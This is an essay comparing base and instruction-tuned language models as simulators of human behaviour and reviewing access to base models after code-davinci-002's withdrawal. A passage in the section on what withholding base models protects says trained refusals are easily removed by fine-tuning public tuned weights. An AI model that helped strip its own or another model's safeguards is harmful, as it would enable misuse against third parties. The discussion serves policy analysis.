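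Overconfidence could explain part of this, because it raises the loss even if a model still ranks the possible words in the right order. A test of this had Llama 2 guess the last word of passages from Lambada, where only the ranking counts. The 7B base model got 68.4% exactly right and the chat version 56.7%, and the average number of guesses needed rose from 7.6 to 10.0. At 70B, the exact matches barely changed (67.6% and 66.5%), but the average number of guesses still rose from 6.2 to 8.6. The larger chat model was therefore nearly as good as its base model at finding the obvious word but worse at ranking the less obvious ones, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

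When the team trained both kinds of model on text from each collection, the tuned models still predicted it less well than the base models. The absence of chat markers in the text is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. Longer training might still close the gap, and so might mixing pretraining data into RLHF, as was done for InstructGPT.

### Recurring phrases

Li and colleagues propose that tuned models are worse at predicting text written by people because they have learned to make their own text predictable. When a tuned model continued its own writing, its most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, the tuned model was slightly less certain than a base model.

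To see what made the tuned models' text so predictable, the team sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that the base and tuned models used about the same share of distinct short phrases. Even so, the most common run of ten tokens appeared on average in 60% of the tuned model's replies to a prompt. About a quarter of its replies shared a run of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. Using software that biologists use to line up protein sequences, the team found that long shared phrases came in the same order across the tuned model's replies, with freer text between them. Base models' replies had no such shared structure. The tuned model's replies were most alike at the beginning and the end.

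Li and colleagues call these recurring phrases anchor spans and suggest that they work as an outline. A long answer has many chances to go wrong, and a model that always returns to familiar phrases avoids text it cannot continue well. A good predictor must instead allow for every direction a writer might take. The team therefore thinks some trade-off between acting and predicting is unavoidable in a model of fixed size, and recommends systems that combine a model that acts with one that predicts.

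The recurring phrases are well documented, but the evidence that they are a form of planning is weaker. A simple classifier predicted upcoming tokens more accurately from a tuned model's internal state than from a base model's, but this would be expected for any text that is easier to predict. A model that had only memorised stock answers would produce the same recurring phrases. The experiment also included no model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, so the phrases may come from the demonstrations rather than from preference training.

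### Survey answers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave an early warning about simulated opinions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They compared models' answers with those of Americans on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 contentious questions from Pew Research Center polls. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites this work as evidence that RLHF moves a model's opinions towards those of particular groups.

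Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used the same questions to test how well base models predict the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Hindus or people with college degrees. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability has to move, and how far, to make the predicted distribution of answers match the real one. So predicting "very likely" when people say "somewhat likely" is a smaller error than predicting "very unlikely". They then trained the models on the answer distributions from 3,229 other poll questions.

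| Average distance from people's answers | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options equally likely | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Base model told which group to answer for | 0.173 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| After training on survey data | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Despite pretraining on text from many writers, the Llama 2 7B base model did little better than assigning every option the same probability. Its predictions also did not follow the level of education named in the prompt. After survey training they did, even for four levels left out of the training data. A label such as "college graduate" may be a weak clue for the base model because few people on the web state their education before giving an opinion.

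The survey training is a kind of fine-tuning, and it brought the models' answers closer to people's. It trains a model to match the whole distribution of answers, which chat training does not. Before survey training, the chat version of Llama 2 7B put most of its probability on one option, such as "A". Survey training improved it, but on questions from a different survey it did markedly worse than the base model given the same training.

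### Simulated people

A population can vary in two ways. Individuals may hold different settled views, or everyone may be equally unsure. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used a task that separates the two. In an earlier study, people chose the colour they associated with each of 199 words, and later chose again. If one person's two choices for "obligation" are much closer together than the choices of two strangers, people have their own ideas about the word. If they are just as far apart, everyone might as well be drawing from the same distribution. For each word w, the measure is

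d = average over people of |ΔE_own − ΔE_others| / √2

where ΔE_own is the perceived difference between a person's own two colours and ΔE_others is the difference between that person's colours and other people's. The human average was 15.82, and every model was well below it.

The other task asked questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and a statistical model estimated the probability that the answers came from more than one concept of a finch. For people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. The paper's summary says that no model reached human variety on either task, but its detailed results include a few models without preference training that reached the human level on this task. Most models fell well short, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals.

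Preference training generally reduced variety further, with some exceptions among the Gemma models. These results provide little evidence about base models, because four of the five comparisons were between a preference-trained model and one that had already been fine-tuned in some other way. The only base model, Llama 2 7B, gave so many invalid answers that the team left it out of both analyses. The effect was also small compared with the gap between models and people. On the colour task, preference training lowered d by about 0.5.

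Murthy and colleagues simulated a population by raising the temperature or by adding a description of a person to the prompt, including race, gender, home town, age and job. Changing the prompt helped more than raising the temperature, which makes sense because a higher temperature makes one simulated person less consistent without creating a second. But unrelated or scrambled text in the prompt added more variety than a description of a person did, so the descriptions evidently gave the models little information about what that person would think.

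### Choices in games

Shapira and colleagues made the largest comparison of base and tuned models as predictors of behaviour. They tested 120 pairs of open models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller's description of a product. The other games were a price negotiation and two repeated matrix games, one of which was the prisoner's dilemma. In both matrix games, each player picks one of two options and a table gives the payoffs.

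The team gave each model the rules and the record of the game so far, then calculated how well the model's probabilities for the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject", correlated with what people did. The last two rows of the table come from separate data on single decisions. In the lotteries, people chose between two gambles and had no opponent.

| | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the tuned model predicted better |
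|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models' lead in the repeated games does not come from the prompt format. They won about five times as often as tuned models, whether both received plain text or both received the tuned model's chat template. Instructions to play selfishly, to respond emotionally or to predict what a human would do made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, the lead was larger among larger models.

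The counts overstate the independent evidence, because many of the 120 pairs come from related models and all of them predicted the same decisions. The team also excluded about half of the possible comparisons in the repeated games, either because a model gave too little probability to valid decisions or because both models predicted badly. Base models still predicted better in most of the remaining comparisons under every exclusion rule the team tried. The human players were playing against language models, though they mostly did not know it, so the results may not carry over to games between people.

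Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal in the last two rows to a difference between norms and behaviour. Labellers reward fair and cooperative answers, so a tuned model learns what people approve of. People stay fairly close to textbook game theory in a single decision, but over several rounds they bluff, bear grudges and retaliate. In the one-shot games, tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Their average correlation with it was 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models and 0.62 for people's own choices.

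I think another explanation fits the repeated games about equally well. From the second round on, the prompt contains the player's earlier decisions, and pretraining teaches models to continue patterns. The results by round fit both explanations. In the first round of bargaining, tuned models predicted better in 61 pairs and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models predicted better in 82 pairs and tuned models in 4. Giving the models a record of the same player's choices in unrelated lotteries would help to tell the two explanations apart, because a lottery has no opponent to retaliate against.

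### Where people agree

*SimBench* gives the best evidence in favour of tuned models. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions on opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other subjects, and asked 45 models to predict how a group's answers would be distributed. The score is

S = 100 · (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform))

where TVD is total variation distance and "uniform" gives every option the same probability. (In practice the lower distance is an average over the dataset.) A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that does no better than the uniform guess scores 0.

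The best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Tuning raised Qwen2.5 72B from 13.3 to 27.6. But small tuned models could do worse than an uninformed guess, as OLMo 2 7B Instruct did with a score of −21.4.

The benefit of tuning depended on how much people agreed. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning added as many as 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank steadily as opinions became more divided, and disappeared when the entropy of people's answers reached about 80% of its maximum. For a yes-or-no question, that is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The base models did better on questions that divided people more evenly than that.

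Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning directly adds 6.5 points, probably because tuned models follow the instructions better, but takes away 1.7 points because their predictions are less spread out. However, the team used token probabilities for the base models and had the tuned models write out a percentage for each option, which gave much better results for them than token probabilities did. This fairly compares each kind of model at its best, but it can't isolate the effect of training. The tuned models' weaker results with token probabilities also help to explain why the tuned Llama did so badly in Suh's survey test, which used that method.

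These results are compatible with those from repeated games, because *SimBench* contains only single questions with no history. The two sets of results also agree about norms, since even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, where an assistant's answers are likely to differ from many people's.

Tuned models have the advantage of following instructions about whom to imitate, though their default character still affects the imitation. The 2025 paper *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* asked tuned models to solve mathematics problems as a strong or a weak student. Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o got substantially fewer answers right as the weak student, but they played the strong student more easily. At least one model wrote hesitant reasoning for the weak student and still reached the correct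 answer.

### Reading times and brain activity

People tend to read a word more slowly when the context makes it less predictable. Psychologists measure how unpredictable a word is with surprisal, −log p(word | words before it), which they can calculate using a language model. In the usual test, described in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers first predict reading times from simple facts such as word length and frequency, then check how much adding surprisal improves the prediction. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) found that surprisal improved the prediction for Chinese at every model size it tested.

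A model that predicts text better doesn't always predict reading times better, so tuning may not harm reading-time predictions even though it makes models worse at next-token prediction. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models fitted reading times best after about two billion training tokens, a tiny part of a modern pretraining run, and then got worse. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) reports that models trained to fit reading times became worse at predicting the next word. Perplexity alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a base model or its tuned version will predict reading times better.

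*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, April 2026) compared language models with human brain activity. The researchers used brain scans of 170 people who were trying to think of original uses for everyday objects, such as a kite, and later excluded eight of them. They gave the models the same task. For every pair of objects, they measured how much the pattern of activity differed in the person's brain and inside the model, then correlated the two sets of differences. They divided the correlation by the highest score that the noise in the scans would allow.

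They also separated ideas that human raters had found more creative from the rest. The table shows results in a brain network involved in creative thought, for versions of Llama 3.1 8B after they had written their replies. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | More creative ideas | Less creative ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.00 (−0.33 to 0.21) | 0.42 (−0.09 to 0.61) |
| Instruct | 0.11 (−0.10 to 0.42) | 0.33 (0.16 to 0.49) |
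| Trained for creativity with CrPO | 0.28 (−0.05 to 0.50) | 0.08 (−0.26 to 0.30) |
| Trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | −0.09 (−0.36 to 0.17) | 0.17 (−0.25 to 0.43) |

Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that creativity training keeps a model similar to brains producing creative ideas, and that reasoning training may do the reverse. The intervals are too wide to say much about base and tuned models. When the team averaged the model's activity over all tokens instead of using the last one, the base model's result fell from 0.42 to −0.11. The median reply was 8 words long for the base model, about 260 for the Instruct model and 852 for the reasoning model. All the versions gave similar results before they began to reply. The team describes its findings as correlations and says it did not set out to test instruction tuning. For that it relies on a 2023 study by Aw and colleagues, who found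 that instruction tuning made models more similar to the brains of people reading or listening.

### Choosing a model to stand in for people

A base model is better than an instruction-tuned one for measuring how likely a person is to write a given text, and for predicting a person's next move from a record of their earlier ones. The prompt must make the form of the answer obvious, however. When Shapira's team replaced the prompt's structured ending with looser wording, the total probability that base models gave to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%.

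For a single question with no history, a large tuned model that states percentages is usually better, especially if most people are likely to agree. For a divisive issue, a base model trained further on real survey answers is the better choice, if the weights are available. Suh and colleagues see such predictions as a way to help design surveys, for example in deciding which groups to sample more heavily, and not as a replacement for respondents. Studies of how individuals differ still need people, since neither a higher temperature nor a list of personal details has made models simulate individuals convincingly.

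## Access to base models since the withdrawal of code-davinci-002

Comparing a base model with its tuned version, or using the two together, requires access to the base model. For GPT-3.5, that access depended on OpenAI running code-davinci-002 on its own servers, and in March 2023 the company gave three days' notice that it would stop. Small and medium-sized base models have since become easier to get, often with their training data and intermediate checkpoints. Developers withhold most of the strongest base models, even where they publish the tuned weights. The usual reasons are misuse, cost and lack of demand, though some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

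### Three days' notice

code-davinci-002 was part of Codex, a group of models that OpenAI had offered since 2021 for writing programs. It was good at ordinary English too, and researchers came to use it as the base model of GPT-3.5. On Monday 20 March 2023 OpenAI told users that it would close Codex that Thursday, and recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo, a tuned chat model, as a replacement. As The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) pointed out, nobody could download Codex and run it elsewhere, so users would have no other way to reach it.

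A developer who posts as jkronand (2023) had been writing a tutorial on how recent prompting methods build up to high scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and had done all of it with code-davinci-002. Most of the papers the tutorial covered had also used that model. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, counted 96 computer science preprints since August 2021 that mentioned Codex in the abstract, and warned that hundreds of papers would become impossible to reproduce. The count could be too low because it leaves out drafts and papers published elsewhere, or too high because a paper can mention Codex without depending on code-davinci-002.

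The complaint holds whatever the exact number is. If an experiment gives a different result on a newer model, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, replied that Codex had been a free, limited beta with heavy rate limits from the start. Then Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote "We didn't realize how much people liked this model" and promised to keep it running for researchers, who would have to apply through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI alone would decide who counted as a researcher, that nobody knew how long approval would take, and that the offer was for a limited time. Few outsiders seem to have gained access. Some business customers kept the model longer through Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists it as available to customers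 who had set it up there before 6 July 2023.

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice. Codex never left beta, so under today's rules OpenAI could probably still have withdrawn it at short notice.

### GPT-4's base model and OpenAI's current offers

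OpenAI gave outsiders very little access to GPT-4's base model. A user in the forum thread *Researcher Access Grant* reported that the application form for OpenAI's research grants included "GPT-4 Base Access" as an option. janus, who had written about mode collapse in text-davinci-002, was one of the few people to get access. In the online discussion *Impressions from base-GPT-4*, janus described the model at length while still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share any of its output, so readers could not check the descriptions against it.

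In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would retire its older models for text completion, the format in which a program sends text and the model continues it. Chat already made up 97% of GPT use on its service for developers, and the company had no plans to release new models in the old format. It did replace the original GPT-3 base models with two newer ones, babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both and recommends two tuned models instead, GPT-5 mini or GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5 mini is due to close on 11 December. OpenAI's public service now seems to have no base model.

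OpenAI is also phasing out self-service fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to start since May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new jobs from 6 January 2027.

OpenAI has expanded access to its tuned models. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that 100,000 researchers will each get a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription. The programme is for science and mathematics in general, and it doesn't provide the model weights and training data that people who study AI itself most often ask for. The OpenAI *Researcher Access Program application* offers subsidised credits for the company's products, which help only if those products include the model a researcher wants to study.

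Amazon sells something closer to base access. According to eCommerceNews, Amazon's Nova Forge service gives business customers checkpoints of its closed Nova models and lets them add their own data at several stages of training. Customers then run the resulting model on Amazon's cloud. This is useful for a company that wants a custom model, but Amazon still controls whether anyone can repeat the work later.

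### Base models released in 2026

Base models are much easier to obtain from developers outside the closed laboratories. Between June and December 2026, four very different developers released base models that anyone can download. Poolside, a company that makes coding agents, released *Laguna M.1-base*. Ant, a Chinese technology group, released two base models in its Ling-3.0 series. *Introducing Olmicro* presents a set of small models from Ai2, the nonprofit behind Olmo 3, and *Prelude 9B* is the first official model from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that the European Union helps to fund.

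| | Month | Parameters | Released with the final base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna M.1 | June | 225 billion (23 billion active) | Post-trained versions |
| Ling-3.0 tiny | August | 7.9 billion (1.3 billion active) | Checkpoints after pretraining and after midtraining |
| Ling-3.0 flash | August | 124 billion (5.1 billion active) | Checkpoints after pretraining and after midtraining |
| Olmicro | November | Five sizes, 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707 checkpoints, training data and code |
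| Prelude 9B | December | 9.1 billion | Checkpoints, code, logs and most of the training data |

The "active" figure is the number of parameters the model uses for any one token.

Ant published the tuned version of Ling-3.0 tiny on 11 August. A developer then wrote on the model's Hugging Face page that people with small budgets needed a version they could still shape, for example with reinforcement learning. In response, Ant published the base models of both tiny and flash on 20 August, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西 in *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026). Both models use the same training recipe, so a researcher can test an idea on the small one at lower cost before trying it on the large one.

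Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. A university group could therefore change the pretraining data and train the smallest model again, which it couldn't do with access to only a finished model. Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps through most of the training, so researchers can also look for when an ability appears.

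The base version of Laguna is free to use commercially, but a novelist who wants to try it has no practical way to run it. Its weights take up about 450 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, far more than any home computer can handle, and no company on Hugging Face's list of hosting providers was running it when Poolside published its model card.

### Strong open models without a base version

Open-weight releases do not always include a base model. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models but no base version of either. Both are reasoning models, and the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory (Parisi, 2025, *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog*).

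Other developers seem to be moving the same way. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, published a base version of Kimi K2, which Munjal and colleagues used to compare base and tuned models. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists a single post-trained model that always reasons before it answers. From the supervised stage onwards, Moonshot also trained K3 to work with weights stored at about four bits each, so even the numerical format of the released weights results from post-training. No base version of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, appears to be public.

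Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December as an agentic reasoning model that customers can customise and run on their own hardware. It too apparently came without a base version. Mistral released a base version of Large 3 in December 2025. When it opened the weights of Large 4 in October 2026, it promoted a finished model with three reasoning modes, and it's unclear whether a base version came with it.

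### How much of a base model is really pretrained on ordinary text

A downloadable "base" model may already have seen a lot of text that resembles an assistant's responses. One source is midtraining, a late stage of pretraining. According to Ai2's published data, Olmo 3 trained on about 6 trillion tokens of web pages, code and documents, then midtrained on a 100-billion-token mixture that included synthetic questions and answers, instruction examples from the Tülu 3 collection, and chains of reasoning written by other companies' models. Ai2 removed the special markers for chat turns because models trained with them wrote the markers in ordinary completions. A base model that never produces chat markers may therefore still have trained on conversations.

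Olmo 3's 100 billion tokens of midtraining are less than 2% of its training, but they come near the end, when the developer is steering the model towards mathematics, code and questions. The five Olmicro models also had 100 billion tokens of midtraining each, which is about 2% of all training for the largest and 16% for the smallest. These "base models" therefore differ in their share of midtraining as well as in size, which matters when comparing them.

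Ant made Ling's final base models by averaging the weights of several midtraining checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate at the end of training. The models have had no post-training, but their weights don't come from any single point in pretraining.

Web text has changed as well. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern's website, argues that people and companies have used ChatGPT so widely to write and rewrite text that even models without preference training end up imitating it, but it doesn't measure how large this effect is. In janus's experience, GPT-4's base model often became repetitive and narrow when the prompt contained text by a tuned model, which suggests how the effect could work. A base model trained on many chatbot replies should be able to continue one convincingly, but it need not write that way when the prompt is the opening of a Victorian novel.

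davinci-002 was cleaner in this respect, because its training data ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Prelude's runs to the end of 2025. Older open models are still available, but they're weak. Ai2 notes that the largest model in Pythia, a widely used research series from 2023, scores about as well as random guessing on MMLU. Researchers who want a capable model and a record of how people wrote before chatbots can't easily have both.

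These problems affect much of the evidence about tuning. If a base model has already trained on instructions, comparing it with its tuned version will understate what instruction data does. The base model may also seem better at acting as an assistant "without tuning" than it would if it had been pretrained only on ordinary text. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoided some of this by mostly using checkpoints from before midtraining. The Ling and Prelude releases let others do the same, so they are more useful for these comparisons than a single file labelled "base".

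### What researchers lose without base models

The most prominent complaint in 2023 was about reproducibility, but that problem isn't specific to base models. A paper that used GPT-3.5 Turbo has the same problem when OpenAI retires that model. In 2023 AI Snake Oil noted that OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months, which is shorter than many journals take to review a paper. Stable weights solve this, whether or not the model is tuned. A commenter in the thread that jkronand started replied that researchers shouldn't invest too much in the quirks of one model when better ones keep arriving. That argument has some merit for prompting tricks, but less for claims about what training does, because those claims depend on knowing exactly which models were compared.

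Measuring the effects of post-training does require the base model. OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 lost calibration after tuning is among the best-known results on the subject, but hardly anyone outside the company could repeat it or find out which stage of training was responsible. Olmo's developers released the model from every stage, which allowed independent groups to compare them, and within months those groups were arguing about which stage had narrowed the range of the model's answers.

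The other strong reason to want access to a base model is to build a different kind of assistant. A tuned model comes with its developer's choices about tone, refusals and what a good answer looks like, and further tuning has to work against them. The starting point also affects what reinforcement learning can add, as *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* showed. Missing base models already hinder such work. Sahu and colleagues, for example, had to work around one when they trained Qwen3 32B.

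### Writers who used base models

The best-known literary use of a base model is *I Am Code* (2023), a book of poems written by code-davinci-002 and edited by Brent Katz, Josh Morgenthau and Simon Rich. According to a review of the book in Kirkus Reviews, the editors came across the model at the 2022 wedding of Dan Selsam, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI. Selsam pressed a button, and in less than a second the model produced a poem in the style of Philip Larkin.

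The three began with imitations of famous poets, then asked for poems in the model's own voice. They told it which poems they liked best and asked for more like them. Morgenthau writes that the work felt more like reading than writing. To Morgenthau, ChatGPT was a star pupil, while code-davinci-002 was "raw and unhinged" and much more interesting. Many of the poems were bleak. One, about how the model felt about humans, repeats the line "my creator is dead" many times before turning to cries for help.

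Base models often get stuck repeating a line, so this ending need not express anguish, though the editors partly read it that way. A request for a cheerful poem also ended in a loop, with "I am the God" repeated indefinitely. According to Hachette Book Group's *code-davinci-002*, the editors almost always used a temperature of 0.7, which makes such loops more likely than sampling at 1. The editors' taste also mattered. Morgenthau admits that they might have published a different poet if they had kept the happiest poems and fed those back, but suspects that poet would have been harder to bring out.

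OpenAI announced the closure three days before the book's copyediting deadline. The editors applied for researcher access to keep working with the model but apparently didn't get it.

janus's account of GPT-4's base model is more technical and just as enthusiastic. janus generated four continuations of about 100 tokens at a time, picked one and carried on from there, often from partway through it. Four was almost always enough to find something good, and more than half of the rejected text still seemed worth saving. The model imitated janus's style and opinions well, then drifted towards other voices, such as continental philosophy, whenever janus chose less strictly.

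It was also harder to use than earlier base models. Small inconsistencies in a prompt could spoil its output, and several times, after a muddled passage, it generated a complaint about the gibberish and then ended the document. Writers who expect a base model to behave like a less restricted ChatGPT would probably give up within an hour.

Neither account is much of a test. The people involved were skilled, spent a lot of time and discarded most of the output, and nobody gave them the same number of attempts with a tuned model. In West and Potts's poetry contest, the base model was the most original on every topic. That contest was small, but it is better evidence that writers lose something. The accounts do show a way of working that suits a base model, in which the model generates several continuations and a person with taste selects from them.

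### Refusals, misuse and cost

The main safety objection is that a base model hasn't learned to refuse anything. OpenEuroLLM acknowledges this about Prelude, warns against mistaking its fluency for accuracy, and advises against using it as a chatbot without further training. 智东西 reports similar advice from Ant. There is good evidence for the concern about accuracy, since InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3.

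These are reasons not to offer a raw base model to the public, but they are weak reasons to withhold it from a researcher or a poet who knows what it is. Each of these developers published its model along with the warning.

The risk of deliberate misuse is a better argument for restricting access. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both say keeping weights private helps prevent misuse. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, and a base model has no trained refusals for a misuser to remove. Mistakenly releasing a model as capable as today's best could do great harm. But a tuned model can be more dangerous in some ways, because it follows instructions better, including harmful ones. When Ouyang's team asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. Someone who wants step-by-step help with a crime would prefer an obedient model to one that may continue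 the request as a forum thread. However, the URIAL results showed that a good prompt narrows this gap, so a base model's weakness at following instructions gives only modest protection against misuse.

The arguments from cost and demand have some evidence behind them. OpenAI linked the 2023 retirements to its limited computing capacity, and chat's 97% share left at most 3% for everything else. Poolside's figures look similar, since its Hugging Face page at one point showed 338 recent downloads of Laguna's base version out of about 6,000 for all four versions.

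Base models get little use partly because the ones on offer have been weak and expensive, though. By 2026 davinci-002 was an old model, and OpenAI's own page for it, *davinci-002*, rated its intelligence "Low". It cost $2 per million input tokens, about 13 times as much as GPT-4o mini. Few people would choose it, whatever they thought of base models in general. Altman's surprise in 2023 also suggests OpenAI hadn't known who was using code-davinci-002. And a few hundred downloads can matter a great deal if some of them lead to studies that thousands of people read. Cost is a fair reason not to host a base model for everyone indefinitely, but not to withhold weights that other people would pay to run.

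Another objection to releasing base models is that competitors could copy them. Pretraining is usually the expensive part of building a model. By Lambert's figures for DeepSeek R1, a competitor that started from a released base model would avoid about 95% of the computing cost. This is a serious commercial objection for a closed laboratory, but a much weaker one for a company that has already published the tuned weights, because a competitor can start from those. Hosted access gives away less. A rival could still train on the outputs, but a base model mostly writes more web text, and a tuned model's answers are more useful for building an assistant.

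Codex also raised a legal issue. In November 2022 the programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub, alleging that GitHub Copilot, a coding tool built on Codex, reproduced programmers' code without credit. Public weights would let anyone search a model for copied passages, and AI companies may worry about that more than they admit.

### What leaving out the base version protects

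Withholding the base model protects less than it seems to when the tuned weights are public, because refusals are among the easier behaviors to train away. In Huang and colleagues' tests, reasoning training more than tripled a tuned model's rate of harmful answers, although it wasn't meant to remove the model's refusals. Someone who tried to remove them could presumably raise the rate further.

Getting the base model back is much harder. Li, Shi and colleagues didn't manage it by training tuned models on ordinary text. Even if longer training worked, it would produce a new model with an extra stage in its history, and researchers couldn't use it to find out what the original base was like. If a developer doesn't release the base model, a misuser can therefore get around this with a round of fine-tuning, but a researcher who needs the original can't.

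Size changes this somewhat, because few people can fine-tune a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter. However, people who can't fine-tune it would also struggle to run its base version, and once one person fine-tunes it and posts the result, everyone else can download it. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge would do better to filter it out of the pretraining data, since any benefit applies to both the base and instruction-tuned versions.

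None of this applies to closed models. If the tuned weights are private, releasing the base weights really would give misusers something new.

### Open weights, vetted access and hosted access

| | Open weights | Vetted researcher access | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone with the hardware | People the developer approves | Anyone who pays |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | No | Yes | Yes |
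| Study of internal states | Yes | Only if the developer allows it | Usually not |
| Further training | Yes | Only if the developer allows it | Only through the developer's own service |
| Monitoring for misuse | None | Possible | Possible |
| Main burden on the user | Hardware and skill | Applications, delays, limits on publishing | Price and the risk of closure |

For small and medium-sized models, open weights are the best form of access for research. They keep experiments permanently reproducible, and they add little danger when stronger tuned models are already free to download. Releases should include checkpoints from before midtraining and a description of the data, or users won't know what their "base" model has learned.

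The risk of misuse is a good enough reason to start with narrower access to the most capable closed models. Vetted access could work, but OpenAI's programme had unclear criteria, didn't promise how long access would last, and gave the company control over what users could publish. A better programme would set a minimum period of access, let approved researchers publish outputs with narrow exceptions for dangerous material, and have someone other than the company under study choose the applicants.

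Hosted access suits writers best, since they don't need weights or internal states. They need a text box, a choice of continuations and a model that stays available until they finish their work. The developer can screen for the worst uses and charge enough to cover computing costs. Older models need less screening. code-davinci-002 is far weaker than models that anyone can now download, so misuse is a poor reason to keep it offline. Legal exposure, trade secrets and the work of maintaining old software are more plausible reasons, and OpenAI could avoid at least the maintenance by releasing the weights.
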